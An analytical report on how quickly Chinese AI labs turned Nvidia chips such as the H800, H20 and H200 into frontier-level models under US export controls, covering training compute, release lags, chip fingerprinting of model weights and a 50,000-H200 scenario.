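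The type of test probably explains part of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a gap of eight to ten months on private tests and four to six months on public ones. Labs can tune their models to public tests, and some public questions end up in the training text. The same analysis found that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1.

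After the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, some commentators thought the gap had almost disappeared. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that people ranked its answers above those of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's best general model until June. But scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published. Zvi's *On Kimi K3* noted that the model's preliminary score on the Capabilities Index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line.

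Government testers found a much larger gap in cyberattack skills. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 took full control of a target with none of 41 known browser flaws, while the best American models succeeded with 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The testers ran only a few evaluations, all in one field, so the results don't show how many months behind Kimi K3 is overall.

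At the end of November, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Recent estimates range from four to nine months, well within the range for 2023 to 2025. There is no clear trend.

Some comparisons measure the gap in performance rather than months. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). A small percentage gap can still equal many months of progress if scores on the test rise slowly. Gaps in months can also mislead, because the four-month gap of early 2026 equaled eight points on Epoch AI's index, while four months of progress in 2024 and 2025 had added about six.

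### Speed, distance and size

A Chinese lab that is eight months behind the frontier does not need eight months to turn chips into a model. Nor does a lab with a hundredth of the computing have to be years behind. V3 and Grok 3 came out less than two months apart, and they show how little these measures have to do with each other:

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Time from chips to model (months) | 14–21 | 5.5–9.5 |
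| Score on Epoch AI's index | 136.5 (March 2025 version) | 138.7 |
| Operations used in training | 3.4 × 10^24 | 3.5 × 10^26 |

Grok 3 used about 100 times as much computation as V3 and scored two points higher, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score. It was the first model in Epoch AI's data to use more than 10^26 operations. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have needed almost 16 years for a run of that size.

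Chinese training runs stayed fairly small through 2025. Epoch AI's estimates for that year's main models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu are all between 3 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, may have used about 1.5 × 10^25, although Epoch AI calls that figure speculative. That is still less than GPT-4 used two and a half years earlier, yet Qwen3-Max scores 145 on the index, compared with 126 for GPT-4.

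The amount of computing power still matters. DeepSeek's methods would presumably have produced a better model with 100 times the computation, and the labs with the most chips also use them to run experiments and serve customers. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

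China had enough chips for a training run as large as Grok 3's. At 35% utilisation, all the A800s and H800s Nvidia sold there could together have finished it in about eleven weeks. But the chips belonged to many companies, which were using them for other things. Tencent had perhaps 50,000 H800s and would have needed all of them for nearly eight months. Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, so Tencent could only just have done it.

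### Could Chinese companies have put more chips to use?

Chinese labs could very probably have trained on several times as many chips as they had. DeepSeek had designed a network for eight times as many H800s as it connected, and ByteDance was already training a single model on more than 10,000 A100s or A800s. Their engineers also mostly knew the same hardware as American engineers. Blablová and Rahman found that developers had trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western chips. The American cases don't suggest that a Chinese company with a working team would take much longer than an American one to train a model on a few thousand new H100s.

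It is much less clear what would have happened with 100,000 chips. ByteDance's 10,000 chips had about the same peak speed as 3,200 H100s, so Meta's run on 16,000 H100s was five times as large and Colossus was more than thirty times as large. No Chinese company is known to have trained one model on a cluster close to the size of Colossus by the end of 2024. The faults ByteDance met at 10,000 chips had not appeared on smaller clusters, and a company going straight to 100,000 would surely meet new ones. xAI dealt with such faults within months, but it had more money than almost any other start-up and an owner who was pushing to move very quickly.

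Colossus is also the only American case with a narrow range of dates for when the chips arrived. Meta was about as slow as DeepSeek if its H100s arrived a year and a half before Llama 3.1, but much faster if they arrived six months before. The American companies, like the Chinese ones, are also a selected group. Inflection was quick to use its H100s, but most of its staff left for Microsoft four months after it announced Inflection-2, and it never released a model that beat the best models of the time. A few dated delivery records from Meta, OpenAI or Anthropic would help more than new test scores in settling whether Chinese labs were slow.

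## How long did the stockpile go on yielding models?

In January 2026, 27 months after Nvidia had to stop selling H800s to China, the Beijing start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, a near-frontier model that it said it had trained on H800s. It is the latest near-frontier model that can be tied to these chips with reasonable confidence. DeepSeek and Moonshot then seem to have moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation, which Nvidia can't sell to China without a licence. The H800s could still have trained models as large as the ones that followed, but the labs apparently had faster chips by then.

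### H800 models of 2025 and 2026

At least four Chinese companies kept releasing models built on H800s after January 2025. The table counts months from October 2023.

| Model | Release | Months since H800 sales stopped | H800s used | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | 15 | 1,500–2,500 | Not published |
| MiniMax-M1 | June 2025 | 20 | 512, for reasoning training only | About 258,000 |
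| ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | 20 | 2,016 | Not published |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 21 | Not published | About 2.4 million (estimated) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 26 | 2,048, for the original V3 | 2.8 million, for the original V3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 27 | Not published | Not published |

MiniMax, a start-up in Shanghai, reported training MiniMax-01 on a cluster that varied between 1,500 and 2,500 chips. It then turned that model into M1, a reasoning model, with three weeks of trial-and-error training on 512 chips. MiniMax put the rental cost of those three weeks at $534,700, or about $2 per GPU-hour.

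Baidu made ERNIE 4.5 available to users in March 2025 and released it for download at the end of June. Baidu reported 47% utilisation, compared with 35–39% for DeepSeek-V3, so Chinese engineers were still finding ways to use more of the chip's capacity two years after it went on sale.

Moonshot didn't publish the size of its cluster. Kimi K2 uses 32 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so training took about 3.0 × 10^24 operations. At 35% utilisation, that is about 2.4 million GPU-hours, or 49 days on a cluster the size of DeepSeek's. Kimi K2 was therefore a slightly smaller run than V3, though it came out almost seven months later.

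DeepSeek and Moonshot each got more than one model out of a single large training run. V3.2 is the same size as V3, but DeepSeek added more training and a form of attention that needs less compute. It trained the new attention on about 944 billion tokens, 6% as many as it had used for V3. DeepSeek measured V3.2's running costs on H800s but may have done the extra training on other chips. Moonshot made K2.5 by training K2 on about 15 trillion more tokens of text and images.

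K2.5 was close to the frontier. In Moonshot's own tests, it scored 76.8% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, then two months old, scored 80.9%.

### What the models' own numbers reveal

Until late 2026, outsiders mostly had to rely on companies' own statements about which chips they had used. In November, Will DePue's *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published by Unemployment Labs, described a way to check. Before training, software fills a new model with random numbers. A GPU generates them in parallel across its processor cores, so their arrangement depends partly on the type of chip. Faint traces of these numbers remain after training, and DePue searched for the chip and settings that would reproduce the original numbers.

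The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had already named their hardware. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations, so some will match by chance. The best chance match should reach about 8 standard deviations, whereas the strongest evidence for each of the six models DePue traced to Blackwell was between 49 and 1,385.

K2 and K2.5 both matched Hopper, the chip generation that includes the H800. But the H100 and H200 leave the same trace, so Moonshot's statement is still the only evidence that the chips were H800s. Moonshot was founded in 2023 and may have rented the chips, in which case someone else bought them.

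Moonshot released a later model, Kimi K2.7-Code, about six weeks before it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. Unemployment Labs found that K2.7-Code was built on Hopper-era weights, but that a small part of it matched Blackwell chips. So Moonshot was still reusing its earlier training run about 32 months after H800 sales stopped, though K2.7-Code isn't purely an H800 model.

In November 2026, the newest models DePue could analyze from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu and two other companies still matched Nvidia's Hopper chips. Some of those companies may well have been using H800s bought three years earlier, but they could also have used smuggled H100s or newly licensed H200s, so K2.5 remains the latest reasonably clear case.

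The old chips were fast enough to train at least some of the models that came next. DePue estimates that K3 needed 2,000–3,000 Blackwell chips for two to three months. A Blackwell B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H800, so roughly 4,600–6,900 H800s could have done the same work in the same time. Tencent probably had several times that many. Moonshot may not have had access to so many, and it would have been unable to use them to serve customers for months.

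### Serving users was the first problem

Shortages of computing power appeared while the stockpile was still producing its best models. In June 2024, eight months after sales stopped, several Chinese companies were limiting use of their AI services, according to *China's AI companies are reportedly rationing the use of their services* (Lim, 2024). Kuaishou, a video platform, restricted access to the test version of its video generator Kling, which it had trained on chips such as the A800. Moonshot warned users that it might run short of computing power at busy times. Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance told business customers with heavy workloads to wait in line.

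A company with 5,000 chips can train a good model in a few weeks and then need the whole cluster to serve its users, because a training run needs a fixed amount of computing while demand can keep growing. Rationing users' access is therefore poor evidence that Chinese companies had too few chips for training. American companies, which faced no export ban, also limited use when demand surged in 2026.

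Shortages in one area can still slow the other, because companies use many of the same chips for both. In November 2023, Alibaba blamed the export controls for its decision not to spin off its cloud business and said they could affect its ability to serve customers.

Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but bans on advanced chips. *DeepSeek's Lesson* (Lin and Heim, RAND, 2025) also quotes him as naming "the embargo on high-end chips" as the main constraint. The claim is believable, since DeepSeek had left room in its network for many more H800s. But DeepSeek released V3 five months after the interview, so a lab could be short of chips and still be about to produce its best model.

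Money did matter later. By April 2026, DeepSeek was trying to raise funds at a $20 billion valuation, reportedly to stop its researchers from leaving for richer companies (Gordon, 2026, *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices*).

### The missing R2

DeepSeek took less than eight months to get from V2 to V3, but sixteen to get from V3 to V4. Many people expected a reasoning model called R2 in between. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had planned to launch it in May but had run into trouble training it on Huawei's Ascend chips.

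According to that report, Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to use Ascend chips after R1's success. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek couldn't complete a successful training run. The problems reportedly included unstable chips, slow links between them and immature software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training but kept trying to use Ascend chips to run the finished model. Preparing the data had also taken longer than expected.

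R2 seems to have been late because DeepSeek tried to replace its H800s, partly for political reasons, rather than because the chips could no longer do the job. DeepSeek also released V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. Both could reason at length before answering, so they gave users much of what they had expected from R2.

Some of the sixteen months went into V4's design. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes unstable training, in which the model's error repeatedly jumped. Restarting from an earlier copy of the model didn't prevent further jumps. The engineers found that the router, which assigns tokens to experts, was making extreme values worse. Their main remedy was to choose the experts with a slightly older version of the model. This slowed training by about 20% while it was on, so the software used it only after a jump. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why the remedy works,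 and having more H800s would not have given it that understanding.

### What trained DeepSeek-V4?

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, thirty months after the last legal H800 sales. The larger version, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which it uses 49 billion for each token, and trained on 33 trillion tokens. The smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion parameters for each token and trained on 32 trillion tokens. In its account of pre-training, DeepSeek gives these numbers and many detailed settings, but not the chip type, the number of chips or the GPU-hours. It had published all three for V3.

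The size of V4-Pro's training run doesn't show which chip DeepSeek used, because its old H800s could have handled it. The run took about 9.7 × 10^24 operations by the usual rule of thumb, three times as many as V3. At 35% utilisation, the old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have trained V4-Pro in about 158 days and V4-Flash in another 41. The total of 199 days is well within the sixteen months between V3 and V4. If DeepSeek really had 10,000 H800s, it could have trained both models in about 40 days.

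Even so, DeepSeek probably used Blackwell chips. A US official told Reuters so two months before the release, adding that the chips were probably in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026) reports that the official wouldn't explain how the government knew. DePue's analysis is much better evidence because other people can repeat it. V4-Flash matched the B200 or B300 and V4-Pro matched the GB200 or GB300, all of which are Blackwell chips. DePue confirmed the V4-Flash match by reproducing it on a real chip.

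The fingerprint shows only what kind of chip generated the two models' starting random numbers. DeepSeek could have generated them on a few Blackwell chips and then trained on thousands of H800s. But engineers normally do both steps on the same cluster, and there is no obvious reason to split them for two models. The fingerprint also can't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law to get them.

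V4's design also hints, though weakly, that DeepSeek didn't train it on the old H800 cluster. V3 sent each token to experts on at most four servers, and V4 drops that limit. DeepSeek calculates that V4-Pro's experts need one gigabyte per second of link speed for every 6.1 trillion operations per second. An H800's connection to other servers carries 50 gigabytes per second, enough for about 307 trillion operations per second, but the chips averaged 385 trillion when training V3. V4-Pro might well have spent a lot of time waiting for data on that cluster. Nvidia's GB200 systems join up to 72 chips with fast NVLink, which would largely remove the delay, but clever scheduling could also have reduced it on H800s.

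Some observers pointed instead to V4's use of 4-bit numbers, because Blackwell is the first Nvidia generation that can calculate with them directly. This is much less convincing, because DeepSeek introduced 4-bit training only in post-training, and 4-bit numbers save memory on any chip.

Huawei's part is easy to exaggerate. Gordon reported that DeepSeek said it had used Ascend chips to train V4. Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026) reported that Huawei claimed some role in training, but that the split between Huawei and Nvidia was unknown. DeepSeek's account of pre-training doesn't mention Ascend. The company does report testing one piece of software, which overlaps data transfers with calculations, on both Nvidia and Ascend chips, but the speed gains it gives are for running models. Hangzhou municipal government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips*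 (2026) also describes V4 as adapted to Ascend for inference (answering users).

Six weeks after the release, a group that included Huawei announced that it had post-trained V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*). This was an advance on the failed attempt at R2, though the group started from a model DeepSeek had already trained. *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reports that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training more generally. Huawei chips may have done some of V4's original post-training, but it is very unlikely that they did most of the pre-training.

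### Did the controls act late, or did they backfire?

V3 and R1 started a debate about export controls that can't be resolved from the models alone. CSIS argues that DeepSeek's success is largely a delayed effect of a badly designed first rule, issued in October 2022. Officials had expected that rule to leave Chinese customers with the V100, a chip from 2017, and thought Nvidia would need years to develop a legal alternative, but Nvidia had one in production within weeks.

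Lin and Heim also argue that if the Commerce Department had banned the H800 sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on H20s, which do arithmetic 6.7 times more slowly. On 2,048 H20s, V3's 54-day run would have taken almost a year.

By contrast, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the controls may have sped up China's progress, because engineers who can't get enough of the best chips have to find ways of using fewer. It adds that once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the hardware and the more efficient methods.

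Under both arguments, we would expect good Chinese models in 2024 and early 2025, either because the H800s were coming into use or because engineers were learning to manage with few of them. The timing of DeepSeek's methods is more informative, and doesn't fit the Brookings argument very well. High-Flyer built its A100 cluster for half the usual price in 2021, before any US rule restricted the chip. DeepSeek published its design with many small experts less than three months after H800 sales stopped, so it must have started the work while the chips were still legal. The 2022 rule and the worldwide chip shortage might have encouraged that work, but the 2023 ban came too late to have prompted it.

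Scarcity better explains the work that followed, such as 8-bit training and overlapping transfers. But the shortage seems to have improved the software while delaying the model, so it is hard to count as a gain in speed.

A lab needs enough chips to test its ideas at a realistic size, but beyond that point a good team with fewer chips can beat a weaker one with more. DeepSeek made a better model than Tencent, which probably had about five times as many H800s, though this doesn't mean that DeepSeek benefited from the ban. Lin and Heim therefore overstate their point when they argue that start-ups with very few chips would be ahead if having less computing power led to better ideas.

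Since 2025, the size of Chinese training runs has been the best evidence that the export controls work slowly. V4-Pro used less than half the computation that Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, a model three years older. Grok 3, from early 2025, used about 36 times as much as V4-Pro. Chinese labs made up for much of this gap with better methods, but they couldn't scale up training as American labs did.

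If the ban was finally taking effect as the H800s aged, as CSIS and RAND suggest, Chinese models should have fallen further behind in 2026, but estimates of the gap in ability show no clear trend. DeepSeek estimates that V4 is three to six months behind. The gap also hasn't steadily shrunk, as it should have if the controls were making Chinese labs better than their rivals.

DePue's findings may explain why the gap stayed about the same. If they are right, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group all started using Blackwell chips in 2026. These labs were among the most experienced in the world at getting more out of old chips, and they still wanted new ones, which is good evidence against the idea that scarcity helps. The findings are also evidence that the controls leaked, so nobody can observe how Chinese labs would have done with only their H800s and weaker legal chips. CSIS had named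 large-scale smuggling as one of two things the US must prevent for the controls to succeed. Some of the Blackwell chips may have been in other countries, however.

On the whole, CSIS and RAND have the better explanation of V3. Labs were still producing near-frontier models with chips sold under the first rule more than two years after the second rule banned those chips, so the strength of the models in 2024 or 2025 is weak evidence of whether the ban would work. It is much less certain whether the ban would have worked eventually, because the labs found other chips before the old ones stopped being useful.

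CSIS also said the US must prevent Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC from producing a Chinese alternative to Nvidia, and on this point the Brookings argument could still prove right. Meituan, a delivery company, says it trained its LongCat-2.0 model entirely on specialised AI chips, and DePue found no trace of Nvidia in it. Liang told investors he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

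In early November, the Chinese outlet STAR Market Daily reported that DeepSeek would train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026)). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950. If DeepSeek completes a full training run on those chips and V5 performs near the frontier, the controls will have delayed DeepSeek but also pushed it towards a supplier that the US can't easily cut off. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia, as it did with R2, old and smuggled chips will matter for longer.

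## How fast would a new shipment of chips become models?

An experienced Chinese lab that received 50,000 Nvidia H200s at a single site would probably release a large new model trained on them nine to thirteen months later. Before that, getting the chips to the lab could take most of a year. In 2023, the labs mostly had to wait for Nvidia and for their own engineers to learn the work. In 2026, they were waiting for governments, and the Chinese government held back most of the chips that the US government had agreed to license.

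### What happened to the H20s?

The H20 is a second case to compare with the H800. About a million of these weaker chips were already in China when ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more in early 2025. Press reports put the new orders at $12 billion to more than $16 billion. At the average price of $12,000 per chip that IFP uses, that would buy between 1 million and 1.33 million chips.

The 1.33 million H20s in the larger figure have about the same arithmetic speed as xAI's Colossus, which had 200,000 chips by then. An H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and an H100 performs 989 trillion. IFP describes the larger figure as over six times the size of Colossus, which is true only of the number of chips.

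Most of the order never arrived. On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send H20s to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion worth that quarter, or about 380,000 chips at $12,000 each, and said it could not ship another $2.5 billion. Even if all 380,000 counted towards the new orders, the buyers got 29% to 38% of what they had ordered.

Chinese companies seem to have wanted the H20 mainly for answering users' questions, which it does about 20% faster than the H100. Orders jumped in February 2025 as companies adopted DeepSeek's models, according to a Reuters report that IFP cites. Nobody has shown that a company pre-trained a large model on H20s.

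The closest thing to evidence concerns Tencent's Hunyuan-Large. A page of Tencent's published code mentions H20s in connection with training the model. US rules forbid using H20s in a Chinese "supercomputer", and about 2,700 of them in one place are enough to count as one. IFP calculates that 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months to perform the 3.5 × 10^24 operations that training required, and concludes that Tencent probably used a larger cluster and broke the rule.

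The calculation is sound, but it assumes that Tencent pre-trained the model on H20s. IFP acknowledges that the instructions on that page cover only fine-tuning, in which someone trains a finished model a little further on their own examples. Tencent may have named the H20 because its readers could still buy it. Tencent also had perhaps 50,000 H800s, and about 400 of those can do as much arithmetic as 2,700 H20s. If Tencent did pre-train on H20s, it went from chips to a near-frontier model in roughly six months, counting from the spring of 2024, when H20s began arriving in large numbers.

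IFP argues more convincingly that a large stock of H20s could speed up the post-training of reasoning models, even though an account of pre-training wouldn't mention them. Post-training these models consists largely of having them write answers, which the H20 does well. The argument is plausible but unproven, and DeepSeek and MiniMax both reported using H800s for this stage.

### Many H200 licences, few H200s

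The H200 is a much better chip for training. It does arithmetic as fast as the H100, has more memory, and keeps the fast NVLink that Nvidia had removed from the H800. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China for a 25% fee, according to JD Supra.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 on the Bureau's processing measure and move less than 6,500 gigabytes per second to and from memory. The H200 scores about 15,800, the same as the H100.

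The exporter has to meet several conditions:

- Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what American customers have received.
- The sale must not delay American orders or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American customers.
- An independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment.
- The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

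The supply condition affects timing because it separates chips in stock from chips Nvidia has yet to make. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) found little evidence that selling the existing stock would deprive American customers, but it estimated that making another 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of the newer B200s, which use the same memory. A buyer therefore has a much better chance of a quick licence if Nvidia can fill the order from stock.

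Beijing turned out to be the bigger obstacle. The US had approved ten buyers by May 2026, but deliveries were still negligible in mid-July (Li (2026), *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first sizeable batches reached the mainland that summer, eight months after Trump's announcement. ByteDance and Tencent got about 10,000 chips each, although the US had cleared each company to buy up to 100,000 (Deccan Chronicle (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments*).

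Chinese regulators told companies to keep most of their H200s outside the mainland, to protect demand for domestic chips. The companies could use them in Hong Kong, but the city has too few data centres and there were worries about its power supply, according to now Finance's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*. Any purchase also needed approval from China's state planning agency.

By November, about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong, as AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reported. The number of chips falls sharply at each step from order to delivery:

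| What the figure counts | H200s |
|---|---|
| Chinese orders by January 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Exports the US volume limit would allow, as IFP estimates | 787,000 to 1 million |
| In storage in Hong Kong, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Total Beijing was reportedly willing to approve, for training only | Possibly under 200,000 |
| Nvidia's licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $27,000 per chip | About 89,000 |
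| Received by each of several large internet companies | About 10,000 |

The 89,000 figure is based on the $2.4 billion of licensed sales that Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's acting chief executive, reported on 17 November. The figure is probably a little high, since some of the money may have paid for other equipment. At the same price, the chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion, so Nvidia can't have recorded most of them as sold that quarter.

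Kress also said Nvidia was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The day before, the US had barred advanced chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If officials enforce that rule, Chinese labs will lose much of their access to chips abroad and need chips at home more.

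Even 89,000 H200s would be a substantial addition. They have more than half the combined arithmetic speed of all the A800s and H800s that Nvidia sold to China before the 2023 ban.

No released model is clearly connected to the licensed H200s. The first large batches had been in the mainland for only about four months by early December 2026. Future connections will also be hard to spot, because the traces that Will DePue looked for in models' weights can't distinguish an H200 from an H100. Unless ByteDance or Tencent names its chips, outsiders may never be able to tell when the first H200 model came out.

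Chinese companies have ordered weaker chips again. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent asked for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that needs no special licence, at about $11,400 each. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*, reported that they might get only 5–10% of the order, starting in early 2027. They want the cards mainly to run models for users, which could free better chips for training.

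### Are there empty data centres waiting for chips?

China has a lot of unused data-centre space, but much of it is in the wrong form for a large training run. In March 2025, MIT Technology Review, citing two Chinese outlets, reported that up to 80% of the country's newly built computing capacity was idle. The figure is a rough upper estimate, but it is consistent with the lack of published models from most of the smaller chip buyers of 2023.

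Vacancy in Chinese data centres was still high in September 2026, although AI companies were short of capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) attributes this to the industry's history of renting space to many small customers. A large training run needs one site with enough power, cooling and network cable for thousands of servers.

An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 50,000 of them draw up to 35 megawatts. The rest of the servers, the network and the cooling could bring the total to about 70 megawatts. That is 0.3% of the 24 gigawatts of capacity that Everlyn and colleagues count in China, so the country has plenty of power. But a company might need a new building to house all 50,000 chips together. Chinese builders routinely finish a 100-megawatt data centre in under twelve months.

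Empty data halls can therefore shorten the delay for a company that has engineers but needs somewhere to put its servers. They don't help owners without engineers, who probably held a good part of the idle capacity in 2024 and 2025. Hong Kong has the reverse problem of chips without data centres. Running all 600,000 H200s stored there would take about 840 megawatts on the same assumptions, or more than eight such data centres.

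### Which stages would be faster now?

**Ordering and delivery** would take longer than in 2023, when buyers often waited many months but needed no licence. Buyers now need approval from both the US and Chinese governments, and either can withdraw it after the chips have left the factory. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, this stage could take only a few weeks.

**Installation** would be harder because clusters are bigger. DeepSeek trained V3 on 256 servers, while a cluster of 50,000 chips needs 6,250. If each chip breaks down once in five years on average, one fails about every 53 minutes. ByteDance's software took up to 25 minutes to diagnose a fault and recover the lost work, and recoveries that long would waste nearly half of the run. xAI trained Grok 3 on an even larger cluster, so engineers can solve this problem, but they can't just copy a system that works on 10,000 chips.

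**Experiments** should be much quicker. The leading labs already have text, trained staff, and software for Hopper chips, and they can test a new design on the H800s they own while technicians install the new servers. Meta and DeepSeek have also since published accounts that should help the labs avoid much of the four months that Zhipu's team lost to failed trials.

**Pre-training** on 50,000 H200s at 35% utilisation would take just over two days for a repeat of V3's main run and about a week for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. A lab with that many chips would probably choose a longer run so that it could train a bigger model, use more text, or both. In two months the cluster could perform about 9 × 10^25 operations, nine times as many as V4-Pro used and about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 3.

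**Post-training** has grown too. Labs now spend much more on teaching models to reason than DeepSeek spent on V3's post-training, and they need to test the models on longer tasks. The computing can still be quick (MiniMax's reasoning training for M1 took three weeks), but extra chips won't save staff much time.

### A scenario for 50,000 H200s

Suppose one of the large internet companies receives 50,000 H200s, half of what the US cleared ByteDance and Tencent to buy. Those chips would have about a third of the combined arithmetic speed of China's A800s and H800s. The table shows how many months each stage would take and the case each figure is based on.

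| Stage | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to delivery | 1 (assumption: chips are in Hong Kong) | 8 (Trump's announcement to the first large H200 deliveries) | 16 (longest wait for an August 2023 order) |
| Power and installation | 2 (assumption: a suitable hall is ready) | 4 (xAI's Colossus) | 12 (new 100-megawatt Chinese data centre) |
| Experiments and early failures | 0 (assumption: done earlier on older chips) | 4 (Zhipu's failed trials) | 7 (Tencent's wait between announcing its H800 cluster and starting its trillion-parameter run) |
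| Pre-training | 1 (assumption) | 2 (DeepSeek-V3) | 4 (Grok 3, estimated) |
| Post-training, testing and release | 1 (GLM-130B) | 3 (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 (GPT-4) |
| **Total from delivery** | **4** | **13** | **30** |
| **Total from order** | **5** | **21** | **46** |

The low and high totals are extremes, since a company would have to be lucky or unlucky at every stage to reach them. The middle total of thirteen months is somewhat pessimistic, because it leaves no overlap between stages. If the company runs its experiments during installation, the total falls to nine months. Some of the cases resemble a new purchase more closely than others. Zhipu's team was much less experienced than any likely buyer today, but it also had fewer than 800 chips to manage.

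Thirteen months is within the 11 to 21 months that Chinese labs took to get from H800s to near-frontier models, although the time would be spent differently. Whether the new model would be near the frontier depends on what American labs release in the meantime. DeepSeek built a near-frontier model with a small fraction of the computing power in this scenario, so a disappointing result would probably be due more to the team than to the chips.

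The 50,000 chips might also go to several owners, as the first H200s did. A company with 10,000 H200s could perform about 1.8 × 10^25 operations in two months, nearly twice as many as V4-Pro used, and could house and connect its servers much more easily than a single owner of all 50,000. Five such companies would produce five medium-sized models instead of one large one, perhaps a few months sooner. If the chips went to a hundred owners with 500 each, most of the chips would probably serve customers or sit idle.

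ByteDance and Tencent each received 10,000 chips in the summer of 2026. Under the scenario's low and middle totals, those chips would yield a new model between December 2026 and September 2027.

### Does 2023 overstate the delay?

There is a good case that a new shipment would become models faster than the H800s bought in 2023 did. Most of the companies that bought those chips were learning to build large language models at the same time, and they only have to learn that once. The October 2023 ban also made the lags look longer. And the H800 was a new type of chip for Chinese engineers in 2023, whereas the H200 runs largely the same software as the chips they have used for three years.

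A lab no longer has to train a new model from scratch. It can use new chips to improve one it has already pre-trained, as DeepSeek did when it turned V3 into R1 and Moonshot did when it turned K2 into K2.5. A lab that put a few thousand H200s into such a project could release a better model within two or three months, long before it could finish an entirely new one. Export officials who look only for the next big pre-training run would miss this use of the chips.

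xAI's record with Grok 3 supports the same conclusion, since it needed less than ten months for a much larger run, including the building work.

### Or does it understate it?

A new shipment could take longer to become models than the 2023 lags imply, because those lags come only from companies that succeeded. A lab that depends on a single shipment might also lack the outside help that DeepSeek may have had, and the new US rule on foreign data centres would make other chips harder to find.

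Experience hasn't made every lab faster. DeepSeek took more than twice as long to get from V3 to V4 as from V2 to V3, partly because the larger model was harder to train. Training runs will keep getting larger, and 50,000 chips would be a bigger step up for most Chinese labs than 2,048 chips were for DeepSeek.

Customers compete for the chips as well. By the end of October 2026, dealers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Per chip, that is roughly four times the licensed price, though it includes the rest of the server. A company that can earn that much from its chips will be reluctant to reserve 50,000 of them for training. Beijing wants imported H200s kept for training, which would help if officials can enforce it.

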